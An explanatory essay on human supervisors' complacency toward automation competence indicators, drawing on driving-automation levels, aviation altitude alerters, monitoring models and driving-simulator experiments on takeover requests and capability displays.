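# Complacency Toward the Confidence Indicator: Do Supervisors Watch the Signal Instead of the Task?

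## Supervisors, competence indicators and complacency

A competence indicator is a display or alert that shows a person how well an automated system can handle its current situation. It may be a percentage beside a computer's answer, or a chime that alerts a driver to take back the wheel. The person who receives it is the system's supervisor, who watches the automation and must step in when it cannot handle the situation. A system that works nearly all the time gives its supervisor almost nothing to do. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have often found that supervisors in this position watch too little, which they call complacency. Designers add indicators partly to remedy this, but a supervisor may then rely on the indicator instead of watching the system.

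### What a supervising driver has to do

Ford's BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. On certain mapped motorways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two BlueCruise collisions by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the driver must still supervise the surroundings constantly, respond to hazards, and take over when the automation fails.

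That job is a real one because, above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered moving, even if they have detected it. If a lorry swerves round a broken-down car at 70 mph, the driver behind it therefore has to be watching the road. Ford chose this limit deliberately, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking for no reason on a motorway endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned about the cruise control in general terms but did not mention this limit.

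SAE International, the engineering body whose terms US regulators have adopted, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). BlueCruise is Level 2, or partial driving automation, which means the system both steers and controls speed on a sustained basis while the driver does the rest. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes lane keeping assistance that merely nudges a drifting car back, because that help is momentary. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the driver's role at Level 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor."

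At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the system does all of the driving within set conditions. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, the driver has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the feature. The driver must still respond in time to a takeover request, an alert to resume control. UN Regulation 157, which covers such systems, normally allows at least ten seconds for the handover. Under SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver must also be receptive to failures in the vehicle itself that affect driving. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) dates the first Level 3 cars to 2021 and finds the technology only in select models.

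A level describes the role the designers gave the driver, not how clever the car is, and a driver who neglects that role still has it. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a new system that can take a car through a city from start to destination. Mercedes still classes it as Level 2, and the driver must supervise the whole trip. The difference between levels matters a good deal for indicators. At Level 2, an alert supplements the driver's constant duty to watch, whereas at Level 3 the driver may stop watching because the system can issue a takeover request.

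### What each kind of indicator claims

The takeover request is the simplest indicator, with two states, silent and sounding. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, calls it a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The sound implies that the automation can't carry on, or soon won't be able to, while silence, which is far more common, implies that it can carry on for now.

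A graded bar covers a wider range of competence but is less definite. Seven segments out of ten should mean that the system is more capable than it was at four. The bar doesn't show how often the system fails at seven, so drivers have to learn that from experience, if they ever get enough of it. A colour change simplifies the scale further by dividing it into two or three bands. The designer has to decide where green ends and amber begins, so the colour reflects the designer's view of tolerable risk as well as the state of the machine.

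Percentages look more exact, and in one respect they are, because anyone with good records can check them. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right, so 80% of the answers marked 80% should be right. The unit is obvious for a program that answers questions, since each answer is right or wrong, but driving has no such natural unit. Suppose a car's display reads 99%, meaning a 99% chance of coping with the next minute. If each minute is independent of the last, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The same 99% would be excellent if it referred to the whole trip. A driving percentage therefore conveys very little unless the display also gives the time it covers.

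An AI system may give no answer, and a driving feature may not switch on. In its chart of automation levels, SAE International (2021) describes Level 3 and 4 features as ones that "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". This is hard for a supervisor to overlook, because there is no output to rely on. The problem arises when the system does run, because people may infer that it can cope. BlueCruise needs visible lane markings on both sides and, for hands-free use, an approved road. The NTSB notes that roadworks alone do not switch it off, although closed or narrowed lanes usually do. The system checks only conditions that its designers could specify and its sensors could measure, so meeting them does not show that it can handle the situation.

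Some dashboard displays are not indicators in this sense. BlueCruise has separate icons for its hands-on and hands-free modes, but they show only which mode is running. A driver who takes them as a sign that all is well is misreading them.

### Misses, false alarms, reliance and compliance

Every competence indicator presents a machine's estimate of its own abilities, and that estimate can be wrong in two ways. In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well a detector separates real events from noise, these errors are called misses and false alarms. A miss occurs when the automation cannot cope and the indicator does not give a warning in time. A false alarm occurs when the indicator gives a warning but the automation would have coped. The miss rate is the share of the automation's failures that the indicator does not flag in time. If the automation fails twenty times and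 the warning comes in time for seventeen, the miss rate is 15%.

For a detector of given quality, lowering the warning threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, observe that designers of alarms tend to set thresholds low, on the fail-safe principle, so misses are probably the rarer error. But Ford's cruise control makes a similar trade-off in the opposite direction. When travelling at speed, it ignores stationary vehicles to avoid braking for road signs.

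Supervisors respond differently to an indicator depending on which state it is in. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, first suggested separating these responses in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and set the distinction out fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the indicator reports trouble. Reliance is taking no precaution while it is silent or reads normal. Together with the two errors they give four cases:

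| | Automation copes | Automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicator normal** | Correct silence: reliance saves effort | Miss: reliance leaves the supervisor unprepared |
| **Indicator warning** | False alarm: compliance wastes effort | Correct warning: compliance can prevent harm, if time allows |

The distinction is useful because false alarms and misses mainly affect different behaviour. According to Onnasch and colleagues' account of Meyer's work, false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond later and some eventually stop responding. Misses reduce reliance, so people go back to checking the underlying process themselves. Someone can therefore obey every warning immediately and still be far too relaxed between warnings.

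Supervisors notice false alarms more easily than misses. After a false alarm, the driver looks up and sees an empty road. A miss goes unnoticed unless the driver happened to be looking or something goes badly wrong, so people who have stopped looking have little chance to learn that they should start again.

### Automation complacency

Complacency, in research on automation, means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found broad agreement on three elements that make this meaning more workable than the everyday sense of a character fault: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and performance suffers observably, usually because the person overlooks a failure.

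The standard in that definition is important because someone who rarely glances at a machine that almost never fails may be doing the right thing. An overlooked failure does not prove complacency either, because even a person who checks at a sensible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere. Onnasch and colleagues therefore follow an earlier argument by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki that researchers should first study where people direct their attention, and only then how many faults they catch.

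Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly through attention. It shows most when other tasks compete with the monitoring. In laboratory work that they review, people who only had to watch the automation caught its failures well, while people who also had to steer and manage fuel by hand caught far fewer. On this view, complacent supervisors are busy and take attention from the one task that seems to run well without them. The review found the effect in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Personality also looks like a poor explanation. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe in *Trust in automation* (2004), participants who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures when reliability was constant, and those who scored low detected 18.7%. If the trait caused the lapses, one would expect the reverse.

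High reliability seems to make complacency worse. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Bailey and Scerbo had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system, which was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable, flagged and fixed faults on several displays. The more reliable the system was, the fewer of its misses the participants caught and the slower they responded, and these effects persisted over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. However, Onnasch and colleagues also list several studies in which people adjusted their monitoring to changing reliability almost as well as they could have.

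The same mechanism could affect drivers. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* supposes a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and asks who would still have a foot ready at the thousandth. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, reports that drivers pay less attention and monitor less with Level 2 systems than in manual driving, and that they often overestimate what the systems can do.

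### Why designers add indicators

If people monitor automation too little because they trust it too much, the obvious remedy is to show them when it deserves less confidence. Lee and See supplied much of the theory behind this. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and leads to misuse, in which people rely on a system when they should not. Distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The more you know* that a distrustful driver may keep driving manually in situations where the automation would have driven more safely.

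If a car copes almost perfectly in dry daylight but badly in heavy rain, a driver whose trust matches its overall record will trust it too little in the sun and too much in the rain. Lee and See say that such trust lacks temporal specificity, meaning that it does not follow the system's ability from moment to moment. A driver could learn which conditions the car handles badly, but that takes experience of failures, which is dangerous in a car. An indicator offers a quicker way. The bar drops when the rain starts, and the driver's trust is supposed to drop with it. The Department for Transport's review accordingly recommends clearer and more intuitive displays, among other measures.

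The reasoning is sound provided the bar does drop. An indicator gathers and interprets information for the supervisor, so Onnasch and colleagues class alarm systems as a very basic form of automation. Everything that encourages complacency about a car can then encourage it about the car's indicator, which may be right for months while a phone or a navigation screen competes for the driver's attention. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that crashes in which Tesla's system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility prompted a US federal inquiry. The question is whether the indicator becomes a second automation that people trust too much, expecting it to signal any trouble and so watching the task less than its miss rate warrants.

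## What complacency toward an indicator is, and when relying on one is reasonable

The worry that supervisors trust an indicator too much contains four separate claims:

1. Supervisors who have an indicator watch the task less than supervisors who have none.
2. The state of the indicator then decides when they watch, so they look up when it reports trouble and seldom otherwise.
3. They cut their watching by more than the indicator's miss rate warrants.
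4. They therefore catch fewer of the failures that the indicator misses than they would have caught with no indicator.

Only the third claim describes complacency toward the indicator, which means watching the task less than the miss rate warrants because one trusts the indicator to report trouble. A household with a smoke alarm fits the first two claims. Everyone goes to bed without checking the house for smoke and gets up if the alarm sounds. This is sensible if the alarm misses very few fires, since patrolling at night would keep the family awake and find almost nothing, but it is dangerous if the battery is flat. An observer who saw only the sleeping family could not tell which case it was.

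Supervisors who are not complacent can also catch fewer of the failures the indicator misses, because any reduction in watching, however sensible, lowers the chance of seeing a failure that comes without a warning (a silent failure). If drivers with an indicator overlook a staged silent failure more often than drivers without one, that is a real disadvantage of the indicator. Whether the indicator is still worth using depends on how many other failures it helps people catch and how often silent failures happen outside the laboratory.

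Each claim therefore needs its own test. Researchers can track drivers' eyes with and without an indicator to see whether they watch less with it, and compare when drivers glance with when the display changes to see what prompts the glances. They can also stage failures that the indicator doesn't flag, to see whether people catch fewer of them. The claim that people rely on the indicator too much is harder to test, because researchers must know how often it misses failures and have some standard for how much watching that miss rate justifies.

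### Watching the display, waiting for the alarm and trusting the automation

A driver with a graded confidence bar on the dashboard may keep glancing at it when those glances should go to the road. Another driver with the same car may look at neither and read a phone until something chimes. Both are relying on the indicator, and both would be unprepared if it missed a problem. But the first driver will see the bar drop from seven segments to four, while the second will notice only a warning loud enough to interrupt. A researcher who counted glances at the display would find many from the first driver and none from the second, even though the second is more exposed.

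A person can watch a display closely and still misunderstand the situation. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reprints a pilot's account of an approach to Atlanta. While setting a heading for later use, the captain pushed a knob in slightly too far, and the autopilot switched from following the runway's radio beam to holding a fixed heading. The bar that tells pilots which way to bank stayed centred because the aircraft was holding that heading, even as the aircraft drifted towards the approach path of the parallel runway. The pilot noticed the problem from the raw signal of the glide slope, the beam that marks the correct descent. Although the steering bar doesn't indicate competence, a driver who watches a confidence bar could make the same mistake, because a processed display can look normal while the vehicle is in the wrong place.

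Waiting for an alarm has a different weakness, since people may not respond when it sounds. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe the Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in the Everglades in 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and they did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. The cockpit voice recorder picked up a chime that sounded when the aircraft left its assigned altitude, but the crew never reacted to it.

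People can also neglect a task because they do not expect the automation to fail, which can happen without any indicator. Wiener and Curry distinguish the automation of control, such as an autopilot, from the automation of monitoring, such as an alert, and point out that a system can have much of one and little of the other. A person can likewise trust one much more than the other. Drivers who trust the car and drivers who trust the indicator behave the same way while the indicator is working, but switching it off and telling them so could separate the two groups. If they were reading their phones, those who trust the car would keep reading, while those who trust the indicator would put their phones down.

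Airline pilots who guard against trusting their automation may still trust the display that shows its status. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline and found that many deliberately mistrusted their automation. One pilot never trusted altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off at a selected height, and assumed it would fail. That pilot is not complacent about the autopilot. Another recommended programming the automation and then verifying the result on the flight mode annunciator, a display of the modes in use. This is a good way to find a wrong setting, but the pilot still depends on a display to know what the aircraft is doing.

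### When a backup alert becomes the main one

In a 1980 list of research questions, Wiener and Curry asked when operators come to use alerts as their primary devices instead of as backups, and whether this is sound practice. The altitude alerter, found in every airliner cockpit, was an early example.

Air traffic controllers separate aircraft largely by assigning them different altitudes, usually at least 1,000 feet apart. According to *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993), a pilot who accepts a new altitude enters it in the alerter and then has to follow the climb or descent on the altimeter. The pilot who is not flying normally calls out when 1,000 feet remain. A light comes on at about 900 feet to go, and on some aircraft a chime also sounds. Another alert sounds if the aircraft later strays a few hundred feet from the assigned altitude. The altimeter and the spoken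 call are the primary means of keeping track, and the alerter is a backup in case both fail.

Pilots writing to a US incident-reporting scheme in the 1970s complained that the approach chime sounded so often that they had stopped hearing it. Others argued that because of the chime, pilots no longer monitored their altitude and instead waited for the sound to signal that the level-off was near. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, later called this "primary/secondary task inversion", meaning that people come to use the backup as their main source of information. Partly because of these arguments, the chime became optional, and only some of the newer airliners had it.

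Palmer and colleagues found the reversal in one of the incidents they studied. A crew were descending to 15,000 feet with the autopilot set to level off there. While both pilots were programming a holding pattern, a mistake in the entry made the aircraft turn left. The captain disconnected the autopilot to stop the turn, which also cancelled the automatic level-off. Although the altimeters were in front of them, neither pilot noticed that they had gone through 15,000 feet until a horn sounded at roughly 14,600. The captain mistook it for the routine approach signal and announced that they had 1,000 feet to go. The alerter was still effective, because the first officer recognised the horn as a warning that they had passed their altitude, and the crew climbed back.

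The same incident suggests why silent failures are so hard to notice. The crew spotted the left turn at once but not the missing level-off. Palmer and colleagues explain that people quickly detect an unexpected event but are much slower to notice that an expected one has not occurred, particularly if it was due at some indefinite time. A missed takeover request is even harder to notice, because the driver did not know that one was due. A pilot could notice that the approach chime had not sounded, since it normally sounds before every level-off. But an alert that sounds only when there is trouble is silent both when all is well and when it has missed a problem.

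Removing an alert does not necessarily send people back to the primary display. In another of the incidents, a crew approaching New York's JFK airport was cleared to descend to 3,000 feet in an aircraft with a dim altitude light but no audible alert. The autopilot indicated that it had captured the altitude, then kept descending while both pilots were occupied with a checklist and the approach briefing. They were at 2,200 feet when a controller told them to climb. The pilot who reported the incident had never seen the type fail to capture an altitude, admitted to some complacency, and believed that an audible warning would have prevented the error. The crew had no audible alert to rely on, but they trusted the autopilot. A fair assessment of an indicator would compare it with supervision like this, not with perfect monitoring.

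Overwork also plays a part. Palmer and colleagues describe redundant checking as a kind of luxury that tired or busy crews give up first, although that is when they most need it. On this account, the backup becomes the main means of noticing problems without anyone deciding to trust it, because it is the only one that still works when everybody is busy.

These incidents come from voluntary reports, and pilots who file them gain limited immunity from legal action, so Palmer and colleagues warn against drawing statistics from them. The reports show that the reversal happens, but not how often, or whether the alerter prevented more deviations than it encouraged. Unlike a car's confidence bar, the alerter can expose an autopilot failure that the autopilot itself has not detected, because it compares the aircraft's height with a number the pilots entered. But the autopilot aims for the same number,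 so the alerter stays silent if the pilots enter the wrong one.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray is closely associated with the argument that complacency can be judged only against an optimal rate of checking, since even a supervisor who checks at that rate will miss some failures. A supervisor with several things to watch has to look away from the others to check one. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher therefore has to work out how often the supervisor should have checked each one and show that they checked it less often.

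The argument also has a moral side. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals when the fault may lie in the system's design. If the designers have told a driver to expect a warning and the indicator gives none during a failure, it is hard to see why the driver should take all the blame.

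Applying the standard can change the verdict on an experiment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and scores the efficiency of each participant's pattern of looking. In previously published data, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the model recommends, but they improved over time. If growing trust had made them complacent, their monitoring should have got worse, so the poor overall performance probably had another cause. The best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, which is surprising if one assumes that more reliable automation should always be watched less.

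Some simple mathematics shows how much an indicator might change the best rate. Suppose that each look at the road costs a fixed amount *k*, because it interrupts something else the driver wants to do. Failures that the indicator does not flag arise at a rate *r*, and each does harm at a rate *h* until the driver sees it. If the driver looks every *T* seconds, the interruptions cost *k*/*T* per second. A failure waits *T*/2 on average before the next look, so the harm comes to *rhT*/2 per second. The total is smallest when

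*T* = √(2*k* / *rh*).

The best frequency of looking is therefore proportional to the square root of *r*. With a 5% miss rate, unflagged failures fall to a twentieth of all failures, and √0.05 is about 0.22, so a driver who used to look at the road every two seconds should now look about every nine. At a 40% miss rate, the best interval is a little over three seconds. Under these assumptions, watching much less can be reasonable, but stopping altogether is reasonable only if the miss rate is zero.

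The harm from a stopped lorry, however, comes all at once. The driver has a few seconds to brake, and a later look is useless. If a failure leaves *w* seconds to act and a collision does harm *H*, each look spaced at least *w* seconds from the last prevents an expected harm of *rwH*. Every such look is worth the same, so the driver should make all of them if *rwH* exceeds *k* and none if it does not. A more reliable indicator therefore doesn't justify looking less often until *rwH* no longer exceeds *k*, at which point the driver should stop looking. This is also one way the best strategy could stay the same over a wide range of reliability.

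So the same drop in watching might be sensible where failures are slow and easy to recover from, but complacent where they are sudden. The driver's role at Level 2 partly answers the question, because it requires constant supervision with or without an indicator.

A driver may also watch too little without being mistaken about the indicator. Aerossurance describes a 2012 paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones, of the safety consultancy LR Scandpower, proposed separating whether people perceive a risk from how much risk they tolerate, instead of talking about complacency. A driver who thinks a takeover request will always come in time has misperceived the risk, and better information might help. Another driver may text despite knowing that the request sometimes will not come, and so is tolerating the risk. Only the first is complacent toward the indicator in the sense used here, because the second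 does not trust it to report trouble.

### A worked example

Wiener describes the defences against error as a series of filters, each of which stops some errors and lets others through. A driver and an indicator are two such filters. Adding the indicator should help, unless it makes the driver so much less effective that more failures get through than before. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

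Suppose the automation fails 10 times in every 1,000 hours. Without an indicator, the driver catches 80% of these failures, which leaves 2 uncaught. With an indicator, the driver catches 98% of the failures that it flags. If *m* is the miss rate and *c* is the share of unflagged failures that the driver still catches, the number uncaught per 1,000 hours is

0.2(1 − *m*) + 10*m*(1 − *c*).

With a miss rate of 5% and a driver who has stopped watching entirely (*c* = 0), the indicator flags 9.5 of the 10 failures, and the driver fails to deal with 2% of those, or 0.19. The other 0.5 come without a warning, and the driver catches none of them. Altogether, 0.69 failures go uncaught, about a third of the 2.0 that go uncaught without an indicator. The table gives the results for other cases.

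| Miss rate | Driver catches no unflagged failures | Driver catches half of them | Driver catches 80%, as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 18% | 1.96 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 4.12 | 2.12 | 0.92 |

A driver who has stopped watching breaks even at a miss rate of about 18%. If the miss rate rises to 40%, as it might in fog, about 4.1 failures go uncaught, twice as many as with no indicator. The right-hand column shows that the indicator is always an improvement if the driver keeps watching as before, so all of the harm comes from the driver no longer watching.

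The break-even point depends heavily on how well people supervise and respond. If *u* is the share of failures that a driver without an indicator overlooks, and *f* is the share of flagged failures that a driver with one fails to deal with, then a driver who has stopped watching breaks even when the indicator's miss rate is (*u* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). With the figures above, this is 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. If drivers deal with only 90% of flagged failures, perhaps because the warning comes late or they don't hear it, the break-even miss rate falls to 11%. If they deal with 98% but would have caught 95% of failures unaided, it falls to 3%. Strong complacency toward the automation therefore makes relying on the indicator easier to defend, because the watching it replaces was already poor.

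The example also shows why overlooking more of the failures the indicator misses does not settle whether relying on it is reasonable. If the indicator misses 5% of failures, a driver who has stopped watching catches none of those, whereas the same driver would have caught 80% of them without an indicator. Even so, the total number of uncaught failures falls by about two thirds.

Something similar may have happened with a real warning device. Wiener and Curry report that accidents in which aircraft struck terrain fell dramatically, in the United States and worldwide, after Congress required ground proximity warning systems in 1974. Pilots complained about the many false alarms. The fall in accidents makes it unlikely that any loss of vigilance cancelled out the benefit, but nobody measured whether pilots watched the terrain less than before.

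However, doing better than a driver with no indicator is a low standard. At the 5% miss rate, a driver who stops watching raises the number of uncaught failures from 0.29 to 0.69 per 1,000 hours. That is one extra uncaught failure for every 2,500 hours of freed attention, or about one in eight years for someone who drives 300 hours a year. Many people would think this a fair trade if the typical result were a wheel over a lane marking on an empty road, but hardly anyone would if it were a collision with a stopped lorry. In the second case, the driver is complacent toward the indicator despite being safer than before it was fitted.

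### Why experience cannot teach the miss rate

To rely on the indicator to the right extent, a driver would need to know its miss rate, which is very slow to learn from driving. If there are 10 failures per 1,000 hours and the indicator misses 5% of them, a miss occurs once every 2,000 hours on average. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, that is nearly seven years, with about 19 correct warnings in the same period. If misses come at random, 86% of drivers will have none in their first year.

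A bad indicator can look just as good. If its miss rate is 40%, far above the break-even point, a driver should expect 1.2 misses a year, but about 30% of drivers will have none in the first year. Those drivers will then have no more reason to doubt their indicator than drivers with the good one. Some of the other drivers will have had a miss without noticing it.

Fog makes the problem worse because people rarely drive in it. Suppose that ten of the driver's 300 hours a year are foggy and that the miss rate is 40% only in those hours. If the automation fails as often as before, the driver will experience a miss in fog once in 25 years. Fog would probably make the automation fail more often, but even at ten times the rate, a miss would come only once in two and a half years. The driver therefore learns about the indicator almost entirely in clear weather, when it is more reliable.

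Wiener and Curry anticipated part of this in writing about automation in general. Operators expect a very unreliable machine to fail and become good at dealing with it. Intermediate reliability is more insidious, they suggest, because the machine seems highly reliable and operators are unready when it fails. An indicator poses the equivalent danger if its miss rate is too low for a driver to notice in a year or two of driving, but high enough to be unsafe once the driver has stopped watching.

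The manufacturer is in a much better position to measure the rate. In the same illustration, 100,000 cars each driven for 300 hours a year would produce 15,000 misses at the 5% rate. That would be enough to estimate the rate separately for fog, rain and darkness, if the company recorded failures the indicator had not flagged.

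## Experiments in which drivers with an indicator watched the road less

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez, 2021) compared drivers with and without an indicator in a driving simulator at the University of Toronto. Drivers who had a takeover request and a capability display were slower to notice early signs of trouble than drivers who had neither. But when they had to intervene, they kept a longer gap to the vehicle in front.

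### The Toronto experiment

The 48 participants, half experienced drivers and half novices, supervised a simulated Level 2 car that steered itself and followed the vehicle ahead at a two-second gap. Its cruise control could brake at no more than 0.3g, far more gently than a driver would in an emergency stop, so it could not always slow the car in time if the vehicle ahead braked hard.

Sixteen participants had a display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another sixteen had a takeover request and capability bars. The remaining sixteen had both of these and a small map of the surrounding traffic.

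The bars were green and appeared to lie across the road in front of the car. Four bars meant the cruise control could cope even if the vehicle ahead stopped dead. Three meant it could cope with braking of up to 0.8g, two with 0.6g and one with 0.4g. The bars turned orange when the vehicle ahead braked within those limits. If the braking was too hard, they turned red, a brake icon appeared and three beeps sounded.

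At 60 mph, a car braking at 0.3g takes about 122 metres to stop, and one braking at 0.6g takes about 61. If the car ahead brakes at 0.6g and the car behind at 0.3g, the car behind must start at least 61 metres back to avoid a collision. A two-second gap at that speed is only 54 metres, so the display should have shown a single bar during ordinary highway following, giving any driver who understood it a constant reason to watch the traffic.

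Each participant completed four drives of about six minutes, with two traffic conflicts in each. He and colleagues designed the conflicts so that an attentive driver could anticipate them. In one, a line of four vehicles came up behind a slow tractor on a bend and braked one after another, starting at the front. The event began when the brake lights of the vehicle directly ahead came on, an average of 37 seconds after the first clue. In the other scenarios, the first clue appeared roughly 10 to 13 seconds before the event. The takeover request provided no advance warning, because it sounded only once the vehicle ahead was braking or another vehicle was crossing into the lane. Half of the conflicts required the driver to act. The cruise control could handle the rest, and no request sounded in those.

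Participants could also do a secondary task whenever they liked. They scrolled through ten three-word phrases on a touchscreen to find the one with a given word in the right position, which is about as distracting as looking for a song in a playlist. A bonus of eight Canadian dollars encouraged them to do the task while putting safety first.

Three raters then watched videos of the road and of the drivers' hands and feet. They recorded whether each driver acted before the event began, for instance by braking or lowering the set speed, or visibly prepared to act, for instance by moving a foot towards a pedal. He and colleagues counted either as anticipatory behaviour only if the driver had looked at one of the clues.

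### Later glances and no early action

The sixteen drivers with the request and bars went through 128 conflicts in total, and none of them acted before a conflict began, though some did prepare. Counting both preparation and action, the odds of anticipatory behaviour were 3.79 times as high with the plain display (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 10.22). Because this ratio compares odds rather than frequencies, if drivers with the plain display had anticipated half of the conflicts, those with the request and bars would have anticipated about 21%.

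The eye-tracking results were consistent with this. Drivers with the request and bars were slower to look at the clues and spent a smaller share of their time looking at them than drivers with the plain display. They also spent more time looking at the secondary task once the clues had appeared.

The difference seems to have arisen mainly when trouble was developing. In the 20 seconds before the first clue came into view, He and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups in how much they looked at the touchscreen. When the clue appeared, drivers with the plain display looked at the touchscreen less and made fewer glances at it of over two seconds, while drivers with the request and bars did not significantly reduce either. The indicator may therefore have had little effect on an uneventful road and a large one when the traffic ahead began to bunch up, although a moderate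 difference could go undetected in groups this small.

Adding the traffic map reversed the loss. The odds of anticipatory behaviour with the map were 2.58 times those with the plain display and 9.77 times those with the request and bars alone. Drivers with the map did not look at the clues significantly more than drivers with the plain display, so the map probably helped them to understand what they saw. To avoid clutter, the map showed only the vehicles that mattered to a conflict, but it also marked the conflict and the paths those vehicles might take, which is close to giving an earlier warning. The simulator supplied this information directly, whereas a real car would have to get much of it by radio from other vehicles and roadside equipment.

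### Longer gaps when the driver had to act

For each event, He and colleagues recorded the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds at the car's current speed, and counted a collision as zero. Dengbo He's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (2020), includes this experiment and gives the size of the differences. The table compares the other two groups with the drivers who had the plain display.

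| | Request and bars | Request, bars and traffic map |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of anticipatory behaviour | 0.26 times as high | 2.58 times as high |
| Smallest gap when the driver had to act | 0.27 s longer | 0.55 s longer |
| Smallest gap when the automation could cope | 0.35 s shorter | No clear difference |
| Trust in the automation (seven-point scale) | 1.59 points higher | 0.94 points higher |

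When drivers had to act, the request and bars gave them about an extra quarter of a second, or seven metres at 60 mph. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about half a second. Still, these drivers did no worse despite having watched the developing conflict less. The likely reason is that the beeps drew their attention back to the road if they were looking at the touchscreen when the vehicle ahead braked, while drivers with the plain display had no such alert.

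In conflicts that the automation could handle, drivers with the request and bars ended up closer to the vehicle ahead. Drivers with the plain display could not tell which conflicts the cruise control would manage, so some probably slowed down as a precaution. Drivers with the bars saw the bars turn orange, which meant the system could cope. It did, so leaving the braking to the car was not a mistake.

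He and colleagues suggest that drivers with the request and bars came to over-rely on the automation, but their results only partly fit that description. The takeover request never missed an event, so drivers who counted on it were right to do so throughout the experiment. But it came late, and drivers who also had the traffic map kept gaps 0.28 seconds longer than those with only the request and bars, which suggests that earlier attention still helped. In *‘A false sense of security’*, a University of Toronto news article about the work, Birsen Donmez warns that takeover requests can give people false security "especially if they work most of the time". This worry is reasonable, but her experiment cannot show how much harm the habit of waiting would do when a request fails to sound, because the requests worked every time.

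Drivers with the request and bars rated the automation as more useful and more satisfying than drivers with the plain display did, and as more satisfying than drivers with the traffic map did. If buyers feel the same way, a manufacturer that relies on satisfaction surveys could choose the display with which drivers anticipated least.

### Reasons for caution about the Toronto result

The experiment had only eight people for each combination of display and driving experience, and each of them spent less than half an hour in the experimental drives. The only consequence of a collision was that one vehicle briefly overlapped another on the screen. Drivers who use a system for months might relax further, or they might see it fail and become more careful.

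The instructions may also have encouraged waiting. He and colleagues asked every participant to use the automation as much as possible and to take over only when necessary. Drivers with the plain display had to judge for themselves when taking over was necessary, while drivers with a takeover request could most easily follow the instruction by waiting for the beeps. Some drivers moved a foot or hand into position but did not intervene until the request came. He and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have recognised the conflict and chosen to wait. They were still watching the road while they waited for the indicator, but a count of early actions alone would not have distinguished them from drivers who had stopped watching.

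It is also unclear which part of the indicator had the effect, because every driver who had the request also had the bars. The published measures cover glances at the clues and at the secondary task, but not at the indicator. The drivers may therefore have watched the bars instead of the traffic, or ignored both and listened for the beeps.

### Bars without an added alert

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the two. Its 215 participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car and watched short documentaries on a head-up display, which puts an image in the driver's view of the road. The drive was a 14-minute film of real city and suburban traffic. One group saw only the documentaries, while another also saw bars beside the picture that changed in size and went from green through yellow to red as the car's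 uncertainty rose. Both groups learned beforehand what a takeover request would look like, so they differed only in the bars.

Eighteen specialists had watched the film and continuously rated how difficult the situation was. Gerber and colleagues used the specialists' average rating, rather than output from a working driving system, to control the uncertainty bars. The display was therefore a fairly sensible guide to when to watch the road.

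Participants with the bars looked at the documentaries for an average of 512 seconds, compared with 473 seconds for those without the bars. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from 48 seconds less viewing with the bars to 126 seconds more. The result is compatible with both a harmless display and one that draws a good deal of attention away from the road.

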